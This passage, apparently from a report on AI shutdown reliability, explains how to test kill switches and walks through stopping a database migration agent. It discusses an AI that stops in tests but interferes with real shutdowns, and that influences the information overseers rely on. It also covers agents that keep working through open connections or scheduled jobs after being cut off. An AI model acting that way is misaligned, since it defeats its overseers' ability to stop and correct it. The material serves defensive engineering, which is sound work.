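RAND warned that models may operate differently in testing environments. An AI system might stop promptly in every rehearsal but interfere with a real shutdown. The earlier formula, PFD = *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*, accounts for this difference through *s*, the chance of failing under real conditions despite passing the test. If 300 clean tests put the upper bound on *p* at 1%, but the system would interfere successfully in 20% of real emergencies, the probability of failure on demand could be about 21%.

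The objection is strongest against a test that tells the system to stop and waits for it to comply. It is much weaker against a test of a power switch that the system can't reach, because the switch works the same way whatever the system does. Engineers can therefore depend less on the system's behaviour by keeping the switch's passwords, network and monitoring separate from everything the system can use. A security team, which may use other AI models, can then try to reach the switch with the same access the system has. If the team fails, that is some evidence that the switch is separate, although a more capable attacker might succeed.

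Detecting a problem and deciding whether to shut the system down remain vulnerable steps, because people may have to rely on information that the system can influence. Power meters and network records from another company provide an independent check, but while they show that machines are busy, they may not show what the machines are doing.

### Stopping the migration agent

The obvious way for the company moving its database to cut off the agent is to change the agent's database password. In many databases, this does not close connections that are already open, so an agent in the middle of deleting records could carry on. Engineers would miss this common defect if they tested only whether the agent could log in again after the change.

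The company can test for this by running the agent on a copy, changing the password halfway through a large deletion, and checking whether the number of records keeps falling. If it does, the shutdown procedure also has to close the agent's connections and cancel its running commands. Engineers should also check for scheduled jobs the agent created, since these may start after the agent has stopped.

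Stopping the agent also leaves the database in whatever state it had reached. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* describes a framework that treats shutdown as a system, with a saved record of the agent's state, a way to reverse its changes and isolation from other agents. The company's test should continue until an engineer has used the records to work out which steps the agent completed and restored the copy to a working state. Meanwhile, the website can stay on the old server unless the cut-off has disconnected that server too.
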